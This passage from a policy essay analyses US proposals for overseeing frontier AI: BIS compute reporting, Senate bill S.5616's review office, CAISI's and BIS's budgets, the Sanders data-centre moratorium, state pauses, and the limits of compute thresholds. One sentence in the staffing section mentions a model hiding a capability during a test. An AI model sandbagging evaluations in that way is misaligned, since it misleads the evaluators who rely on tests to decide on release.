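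A cluster also had to have fast enough connections between its machines. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) notes that BIS raised this requirement from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. The imagined cluster in Ohio, with a top speed of about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would have fallen just short of the cluster threshold, but a training run slightly longer than 36 days would have crossed the model threshold.

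Four times a year, a company would email BIS about any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. Reports on both would go to the same address. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get another 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions. A company that stopped these activities would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. According to Mayer Brown, a company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year's imprisonment.

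For an evaluator, the most useful part was the requirement to report plans six months ahead. A company could start and finish a 36-day run between two quarterly deadlines, but it would normally have had to declare its plans before the run began. BIS thought that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds and estimated that the new reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, that is about 333 hours each, which is very little for a company that can afford a frontier cluster.

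Even so, the scheme put the two subjects into the same correspondence but did less to combine their substance. The Federal Register notice lists four topics that BIS's questions would have to cover: training activities, ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results, and other information about safety or national security. The first three are about models, and the last is a catch-all. The notice repeats the order's requirement to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but the list of required topics doesn't include them. BIS could have added them, since the list was a minimum.

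BIS would also have read the developers' own test results without running any tests. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was responsible for testing models and sat in a different part of the same department. BIS could not have stopped a release based on what it read. It said it needed the information to judge whether the defence industry could rely on these models and whether enemies might use them, though Mayer Brown expected the reports to also inform later controls.

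President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* confirms that BIS had not issued a final rule by then. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains that a general freeze on new regulations also paused the proposal until the new administration had reviewed it. Some Republicans in Congress already thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for the purpose, and BIS never finalized the rule.

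The instruction to keep collecting reports therefore lapsed for models and clusters at the same time. SC Media listed continuous monitoring and reporting among the requirements that the revocation halted. BIS had information on the industry from the January 2024 survey, but without updates it soon went out of date.

The AI Safety Institute survived because, according to ARI, the Commerce Department had set it up under powers that NIST already had, so it didn't depend on the order. This favours keeping the functions somewhat independent, since revoking the order ended all the reporting but left the testers in place. The argument is limited, though, because a law passed by Congress would have protected a combined scheme much better than an executive order did.

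### Senate bill S.5616

Congress received a bill for a combined office a month before the revocation. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced S.5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on December 19, 2024. The title of its main oversight section covers models, chips and cloud services together. That Congress ended fifteen days later without voting on the bill, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

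The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would first design an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks that measured a model's uplift over a set baseline. It could not require tests for any other kind of risk.

A developer that wanted to release a frontier model would run this evaluation itself and send in the results. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. It would judge the results against a standard scoring guide and could demand more material. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce a risk to national security, it could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to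 prison for up to ten years.

This part resembles drug regulation, because the FDA also relies on company-run trials. It would have given an American evaluator a power that CAISI still doesn't have. However, the bill has a weakness in its drafting: it forbids the release of a model that the office has already prohibited, but doesn't expressly make a developer wait during a review. The commerce secretary could have addressed this in regulations on timing.

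The bill would require far less of data centres. The owner of a site with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second would have to report only the site's location and who owns it. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that capacity.

| | BIS proposal | S.5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results | Results of the office's evaluation, and compliance with testing and cybersecurity standards |
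| Cluster or data-centre owner reports | Existence, location and total computing power, as the order required | Location and owner's name |
| Timing | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Notice and test results before release |
| Power over release | None | Prohibition after a review |

If the Ohio operator added enough chips to be covered, its report would give the office an address and a company name. The office wouldn't learn who was renting the chips or when a training run would start. It would know that the site had reached the threshold but not how far it had exceeded it, so even about clusters it would know less than BIS was supposed to learn under Biden's order. Nothing in the bill connects the register of data centres to the review of a model, so an official could complete the 90-day review without consulting the register.

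The bill does more about customers. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to record the name, ultimate ownership and location of foreign customers, and report any who might threaten national security. The office would write the standards for these checks, in effect taking on part of what BIS attempted with its proposed know-your-customer rule. But the Ohio data centre's tenant is American, so the checks wouldn't apply to it.

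The bill misses its best opportunity on security. It gives CISA, not the new office, the lead in writing cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. Developers would have to follow the standards and report to the office, which could also find ways to verify their compliance. The bill puts no such duty on data-centre owners. If a developer rented its cluster, the office could question the developer about its security, but the bill gives the office no express right to enter the data centre.

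The staffing provisions follow the same pattern. The bill requires expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, which suits an office that studies weapons risks from models. It doesn't mention electrical engineering, construction, chip supply chains or inspection, though the head of the office could add other fields. Each of eight named agencies, including BIS and the Energy Department, would also have to lend at least one employee for a year or more. One person on loan from BIS would be a useful contact but could hardly run an inspection programme.

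A defender of the bill could reply that its sponsors only wanted to know where the largest data centres were, not to regulate them in detail, and that a two-line report costs a company almost nothing. Recording locations is a reasonable aim for a register. It would be a problem, though, if people saw data centres in the office's remit and assumed that someone there was supervising them. S.5616 would have created an office that reviewed models and kept a list of data-centre locations, while other agencies would still have had to do nearly all the facility regulation.

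### Could one staff do both jobs?

S.5616 authorised $50 million for the office. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, but the figure indicates roughly how large an office the bill's sponsors had in mind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that studies innovation policy, estimates the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI to be about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $50 million would pay for about 143 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts.

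The bodies that exist today are of very different sizes.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Some of NIST's 93 AI positions | Model evaluation and AI standards |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff | Model evaluation and safety research |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 | Supervision of general-purpose models and other AI policy |
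| BIS | $235 million | 585 funded positions in 2024 | Export controls, tariff investigations, supply-chain rules |

The figure for CAISI comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that also puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Other figures differ slightly. The IFP arrives at about $15 million by adding a share of a government technology loan, while NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million for 2027 and a request for $27 million. BIS's budget comes from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, and its number of positions from a GAO audit. The European and British staff numbers are those bodies' own public figures. They aren't directly comparable because the AI Office's total includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, many of whom don't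 work on frontier models.

CAISI doesn't have enough people for its present job. The IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out the evaluation, monitoring and standards work that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A minimal version, with basic tests and little contact with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million, which is close to what NIST has requested. Neither estimate includes data-centre inspections. The IFP wants more money for CAISI, so it has a reason to estimate high, but the British budget suggests that $84 million isn't extravagant.

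NIST's request also shows what kind of staff an evaluator looks for. It lists 34 new positions, including AI research scientists, evaluation scientists, data scientists, computer scientists and "Senior Cyber Offense Specialist" posts. None of the job titles relates to power systems, buildings, permits or export licences.

Evaluators already get some of the expertise they need from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, Scale AI, which specialises in testing, built the benchmark with CAISI, and people with doctoral-level training reviewed the questions. If CAISI needs a partner to write a chemistry test, it would also need one to assess a substation. A combined office could hire contractors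 for that work, but it would then have to manage a second group of outside experts when its staff was already too small to manage the first.

BIS has more people, but they are busy. Kessler (2026), the head of the agency, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, and he asked for $301 million and 669 positions. Its agents pursue companies that ship chips and chip-making equipment to forbidden buyers, including a group accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia. BIS also investigates imports for possible tariffs and keeps Chinese and Russian technology out of American cars. Few of the skills this work requires would help anyone judge whether a model had hidden a capability during a test.

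So one staff could not do both jobs, at least with today's people and budgets. One office with two staffs, like the FDA, is a more serious proposal, but the two staffs would have to share money and attention. If Congress had merged CAISI and BIS in 2026, the new body would have had about $245 million, roughly 4% of it for model evaluation. Even if Congress granted both agencies' requests for 2027, that share would rise only to about 6%.

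The larger half would also have more impressive results to report. Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The equivalent measure in NIST's request is the number of evaluation reports CAISI publishes, which would be eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. A director defending both budgets would find the penalties much easier to explain, and Biber expects an agency in that situation to neglect the goal that is harder to measure.

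A merger would also put both functions under the same political pressure. In November 2026 ABC News reported that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared it would soften findings that embarrassed the industry. BIS and CAISI already answer to the same commerce secretary, so keeping them separate offers only modest protection. But if one director held both jobs, dismissing that person could disrupt chip enforcement and model testing at once.

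Congress has been moving towards a permanent CAISI rather than a merged agency. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding.

A smaller merger would be easier to justify. CAISI could take on the security of model weights, the one part of facility regulation that directly concerns the models it tests. The cyber specialists it wants to hire know how attackers break into networks, because they have to judge whether a model can do it. With some training in physical security, they could also check whether an intruder could reach the weights in the Ohio data centre. They would need a legal right to enter the building even when the developer only rents it. They would also have to start work before the model finished training, since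 a thief can copy it long before its developer asks to release it.

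## The case for halting construction until models are reviewed

Some members of Congress would use the government's power over construction to force a decision about AI models. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to stop work on AI data centres throughout the United States until Congress passes several laws on AI, including one that requires federal approval of AI products before release. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the House version in June.

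### What the bill would freeze, and for how long

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data centre as a site of any size used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The definition also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI computing: either racks (cabinets of servers) that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts, or cooling systems that carry liquid to the hardware. Adjoining buildings under common control count as one site, so a company couldn't avoid the bill by dividing a large campus into small halls.

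From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one. If the imagined site in Ohio were unfinished, the crews would have to stop work. If it were already running, it could keep running, and its tenant could train a frontier model there and release it without review. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but its definition of a data centre includes the servers as well as the building, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count. Existing sites would then stop gaining computing power with each new generation of chips.

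The freeze would end only when Congress had met all of its many conditions and expressly terminated it. The condition about models requires the federal government to "review and approve" AI products before release to make sure, among other things, that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth of AI companies with the public. Data centres built after the freeze could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

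The condition about models names no agency, risk threshold or test, whereas S.5616, the 2024 bill for a combined office, at least set out who would review a model and how long the review could take. The word "products" may also exclude a model that a company uses only internally.

The bill is much more specific about buildings. Every quarter, the energy secretary would publish each AI data centre's water use, energy use, emissions, noise, wages and land deals, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the figures. The secretary could ask for more, but the required list doesn't cover the models, the chips or the tenants.

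### Its prospects after the November elections

The bill began with little support. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed the Senate version in committee in April with no cosponsors. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with the backing of nine other representatives, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee was preparing to vote on data-centre energy legislation but not on a moratorium.

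The November 3 elections gave the idea more powerful supporters. Democrats won both chambers, and Sanders wrote that they "must deliver" a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley, the Republican who wants mandatory model tests at the Energy Department, urged his party to act on data centres before it lost its majority, and that his plans included a moratorium. On November 17, House Democrats and newly elected members held a press conference outside the Capitol to demand passage of the Sanders bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) says they included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee.

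Congress had not passed the bill by then, and it will lapse in January 2027. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, quotes a researcher at the R Street Institute who expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but can't tell how much support it will attract. Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*, report that Brett Guthrie, the present chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, is firmly opposed. Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, supports a moratorium and would normally take over as chairman. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could still veto a moratorium.

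The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits of large developers, is before the same committee. Members who want oversight of models could therefore pursue it directly, without stopping construction.

### Why supporters start with buildings

Supporters can point out that American officials already know how to stop construction, while CAISI can't demand to see a model. Data centres take a long time to build and are easy to see, so an inspector can visit a site to check whether work has stopped. A company also can't begin a training run on a cluster that hasn't been built. Slower AI development would "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

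A halt would also give companies that oppose regulation a reason to lobby for it. At present, they can keep building and releasing models for as long as Congress fails to pass a law. Under the moratorium, every month of inaction would cost them money.

The bill quotes executives who say they would slow down if others did too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. A federal halt would bind every American company at once, so none would lose ground to an American rival by obeying it.

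The bill would limit foreign rivals through an export ban. From the day it became law, the commerce secretary would have to block sales of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Almost every country, including the United States, would lack such laws at first. The ban would probably stop further shipments to G42 and Humain, the Gulf companies whose purchases the Commerce Department approved in 2025.

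### Purser's objections

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but rejects the moratorium. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she calls it a "double-bank shot", a billiards term for a shot that bounces off two cushions before reaching its target. The bill would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and either step can fail.

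Purser focuses on the link between buildings and compute. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because the weapons need rare materials. A data centre needs land, electricity, cooling, fibre-optic cable and chips, and only the chips are hard to find elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of concerns about energy and land, but construction continued elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

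Singapore is the essay's only example of construction continuing elsewhere after a pause, and the pause may not have been the cause. The countries where construction continued have cheaper land and growing economies, so the companies might have invested there anyway. Singapore also wanted to relieve its own grid, and building a data centre in Malaysia instead still achieved that. Relocation matters much more for AI safety, because a model trained in Malaysia can do the same harm as one trained in Singapore.

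The bill's export ban is meant to address relocation, and it further weakens the comparison with Singapore. Singapore had no control over the chips going into its neighbours' data centres, whereas the United States has a good deal of control over the chips other countries use. Purser argues that this control is eroding because long-lasting restrictions have pushed China to develop its own chips and use them more efficiently. She doubts that the United States should use what remains to press its labour and environmental rules on other countries. A ban that required only safety rules would be easier for other governments to accept.

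The link between compute and capabilities is also loose, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's computing power doubles every year and that better methods double what it gets from each operation. After *t* years its effective computing power has grown by a factor of

2ᵗ × 2ᵗ = 4ᵗ.

A freeze that stopped all hardware growth would reduce this to 2ᵗ, so a sixteen-fold gain would take the company four years instead of two. The delay might be longer, because researchers need chips to discover better methods, or shorter, because a company can move chips from serving customers to training. Two extra years would be valuable if Congress used them, but the models would keep improving in the meantime.

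Purser also objects that the bill would halt construction of many data centres that have little to do with frontier AI. AI made up about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, and companies also use large sites with dense racks for ordinary cloud services. The sponsors have a practical reason for such a broad definition. Officials would have to apply it before a site opened, so it relies on physical features an inspector can check, such as a rack's power supply or cooling pipes. A definition based on the owner's stated plans would be narrower but easy to evade.

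Her most damaging criticism is that the list of conditions ties so many problems together that Congress is less likely to solve any of them. The list also weakens the supporters' argument about lobbying. An AI company would gain little by accepting pre-release review alone, because it still could not build until Congress had settled job losses, wealth sharing, subsidies and union labour.

Purser wants Congress to deal with data centres and model evaluation separately. It could protect communities from the harms of data centres, and fund a safety institute with more power than CAISI to make developers submit frontier models for evaluation. She also favours chip export controls without the bill's other conditions, and legal protection for employees who report dangers.

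The Cato Institute makes a different objection, that a federal halt would let Washington decide what happens on individual plots of land. The moratorium would put data centres under federal control at once and leave AI models to a later law, which is nearly the reverse of what defenders of separate regulators want.

### The argument about allies

A reader of Asterisk replied that legislation with no chance of passing can still bring people together. People who join the debate because of their electricity bills may hear about the risks of advanced AI for the first time, from politicians who also take those bills seriously. The reader compared this with the campaign for more housing, in which property developers and socialists work together despite disliking each other. A later version of the legislation could then include more of Purser's ideas.

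Writers who worry about AI catastrophe are divided over whether to join such a coalition. Some expect even a year's freeze to delay frontier models by only a few months, and fear a surge in capabilities when construction resumes. They also think the public would see the campaign as being about water and power, and that later proposals to oversee compute would then face opponents who already associated AI safety with environmental campaigning and left-wing politics. They would rather put their effort into an international ban on superintelligence, verified by inspections of computing sites.

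Others want to work with opponents of data centres because those opponents are winning. A county that bans construction could add a clause against releasing untested models. A court might strike the clause down, but by then people would have started asking what counts as an untested model. Sceptics reply that most local opponents would be satisfied if the data centre were built elsewhere, perhaps in a country where American law wouldn't apply.

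In November, voters backed some form of restriction or ban in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Trapnell (2026) counts in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Trapnell reports that their concerns were water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. These voters are strong allies for anyone who wants fewer data centres, but there is little sign that they were voting about what models can do.

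Now that Hawley, a Republican, has called for a moratorium, it seems less likely that one would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. But he is unusual in also asking who is liable when AI agents act on their own. Newsweek reports that Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican who supports local moratoriums, objects mainly to the strain on utilities and to tax breaks.

### State and local halts

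States and towns have gone much further than Congress. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 15 states had considered pauses by July and at least 100 localities had adopted them. The first bill to pass a state legislature, in Maine, would have stopped permits for sites above 20 megawatts until November 2027. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*, Governor Janet Mills supported a pause but vetoed the bill in April because it didn't exempt a project at a former paper mill.

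New York was the first state to impose a halt. In June, its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order on July 14 instead of signing the bill. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the order suspends discretionary state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete. Local governments can still issue their own permits. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed end date and lasts until the state finishes an environmental review.

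That review covers energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Nobody has to test a model before the permits resume. The order exempts sites used mainly for research or education, including Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for AI research. That exemption would be odd in a measure against dangerous models. A commercial operator can also avoid the order by staying just below 50 megawatts, although a cluster of that size could finish the Ohio company's training run in about ten weeks.

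| | Sanders bill | New York order | Maine bill | Texas freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling; any site running AI "at scale" | 50 MW or more | Over 20 MW | Data centres seeking a grid connection |
| What stops | Construction and upgrades | State environmental permits | Permits | Grid approvals |
| What ends it | New federal laws | An environmental review | A date, November 2027 | An audit |
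| Model review before it ends | Congress must require it by law | None | None | None |
| Outcome | Not passed | In force from July 2026 | Vetoed | Ordered in August 2026 |

The Texas freeze concerns the grid. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that about 1,800 projects had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Many were speculative, and only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. Depp would make applicants pay deposits and prove that they controlled their sites, which would remove the speculative projects without delaying the real ones. A frontier developer with money and a finished design would pass those checks easily, whatever its model could do.

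Later state action has followed the same pattern. *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026) reported in September that Maryland's governor had proposed rules for data centres but no pause. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. In Ohio, four cities voted in November to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other communities voted for outright bans. The imagined operator could not build in any of the nine but could still build in much of the state.

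Brookings argues that such pauses work only if officials use the time to gather information. Estimates of data centres' effects vary widely because companies keep the underlying figures private. Brookings recommends audits or reporting requirements, agreements that secure benefits for nearby communities, and binding protection for other electricity customers. The quarterly reports in the Sanders bill would supply much of the missing information, and Congress could require them without stopping construction.

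### How much a halt could do for model safety

A national halt would work best against training runs that need larger clusters than any that exist now. It would also limit how many copies of a powerful model companies could run for their customers. It would do much less about models that developers can train on existing hardware. If the Ohio cluster were finished before the halt began, it could perform about 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for ten training runs of the size specified in Biden's order. The halt also would not affect a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 once its weights were free to download.

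The bill also assigns no one to prepare for the reviews that are supposed to follow. While construction is halted, CAISI would receive no money, staff or right of access, and no help developing the tests a future reviewer would need. After two years of delay, the government could still be no closer to being able to approve or reject a model.

A better version of the freeze would fund that work from the first day and cover only sites large enough for frontier training. It would end when a law on pre-release review took effect, so AI companies could lift the freeze by accepting review. Congress would still have to decide whether to stop billions of dollars of construction to obtain a law it could pass without a freeze.

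## What facility records can and cannot reveal about a model

Much of the disagreement over how to organise the two functions is about how much an official can learn about a model from the site where a developer trained it. A site's records list its chips, power use and customers. An official can use these records to calculate the largest training run the site could finish in a given time. It is less clear how much an official can infer about a model from the size of its training run.

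### From megawatts to training runs

S.5616, the 2024 Senate bill for a combined office, would have required reports from data centres that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a site completes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real clusters are slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of top speed the run takes about 29 days.

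The Sanders bill and the New York order measure sites in megawatts instead. Comparing them with S.5616 requires a figure for chips per megawatt. Pilz and Heim's estimates imply about 800 H100 chips per megawatt. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. That is the equivalent of about 640 H100s per megawatt. The table uses both ratios and assumes a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

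| Site | H100 chips or equivalent | Top speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of top speed | Size limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 13,000–16,000 | 1.3–1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 181–227 days | None |
| 50 MW | 32,000–40,000 | 3.2–4 × 10¹⁹ | 72–91 days | Sanders bill, New York order |
| 100 MW | 64,000–80,000 | 6.4–8 × 10¹⁹ | 36–45 days | Sanders bill, New York order |
| 125–157 MW | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 29 days | Sanders bill, New York order, S.5616 |

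The imagined 100-megawatt site in Ohio could therefore train a frontier model in five or six weeks without having to report under S.5616. A 20-megawatt site would need at least half a year for the same run. But it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in 18 to 23 days, and it is too small to be covered by the New York order.

Conversely, a 60-megawatt data centre full of ordinary processors for banking and email exceeds New York's limit, although it could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. Chips also keep improving, and if a future chip did four times as much work per watt as the H100, a site of 31 to 39 megawatts would reach 10²⁰ operations per second. The site would then have to report under S.5616, but the New York order would not apply to it.

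Even a limit set in operations per second can be ambiguous. The U.S. Senate bill counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how precise the numbers must be. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. An owner of 50,000 chips could therefore reach the limit at the 8-bit rate but fall far short of it at the 16-bit rate.

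These differences matter most for medium-sized sites. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* reports that 28 large data centres are waiting to connect to the state's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts, or about 346 megawatts each on average. A site of that size would exceed all three limits if its owner filled it with AI chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give numerical limits. Their limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two of the proposals ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and cap the speed of a cluster, one at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the other at 10¹⁹. A developer would need at least 116 days to reach the banned size under the first cap and more than three years under the second. A low speed limit gives inspectors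 time to notice a forbidden run, as long as the developer can't secretly join several clusters.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws on AI models mostly base their thresholds on total computation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at the largest AI developers, set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's.

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since training computation is not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be.

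No public register lists the models above these thresholds. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It listed only two above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure it calls speculative.

The best available figure for the end of 2026 is a projection. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Both thresholds will soon cover many models rather than a few exceptional ones.

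A model's training computation is difficult to determine because many developers keep the relevant figures private. When Epoch AI can't calculate it from the model's size or hardware, it often uses benchmark scores to make an estimate. On models whose true figures Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of that size could put the true figure above 10²⁶.

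Outsiders estimate a model's computation from its test results, even though the law uses computation to decide which models should be tested. A cloud provider's billing records would give a regulator a much better starting point because they would not depend on how well the model performed, although they would also include chips that the developer used for other purposes.

### How closely computation tracks ability

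The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers increase computation, data and the number of weights together. Errors fall smoothly, but practical skills improve much less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped when training computation reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Even if they are right, a regulator who knew only the amount of computation could not have predicted when the model would start adding correctly.

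The best recent evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effect of computation from the effects of general progress in methods, each company's own techniques, and the peculiarities of individual models.

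At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90% of performance. The best models' training runs grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which swamped everything else. Across the whole sample, multiplying computation by ten raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A model that answered half the questions correctly would rise to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.79)) ≈ 69%.

Among smaller models below the frontier, however, some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Among models from the same company, after allowing for release date, those near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Across all 809 models, computation explained only about a third of the variation in scores.

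These results are limited evidence about dangerous models. The data end in March 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were still new. MMLU-Pro also doesn't test hacking or biology, and specialised skills may correlate less closely with computation. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the efficiency gap between individual models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold.

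Even at the frontier, more training compute does not always produce a markedly better model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Better methods make the thresholds less reliable over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that improved algorithms are worth a doubling of computation every nine months. At that rate, three years bring four doublings, and a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs

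10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴,

which is below even the European threshold. Mertens and colleagues found slightly faster progress, a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024.

This makes it hard to know whether to raise or lower a threshold. A regulator who wants to examine the newest and strongest models should raise it, because 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer unusual. But developers need less computation each year to reach a particular ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network, so a regulator worried about one such ability should lower the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold as technology changes, but it can't use a formula to choose between these aims.

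### Gaining ability without a large training run

Developers have several ways to make a model more capable while staying below a threshold. One is distillation, in which they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company might use distillation to avoid the EU's 10²⁵ presumption. It would train a large teacher, keep it out of Europe, and sell only a student that was nearly as good. The Commission can partly address this by classifying a model as high-impact on the basis of benchmarks and other evidence, but only if somebody evaluates the student.

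Harned also describes an experiment in which researchers linked six openly available models so that each could build on the others' answers. Together, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. Training each of the six took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it is unclear which computation a regulator should count for the combination.

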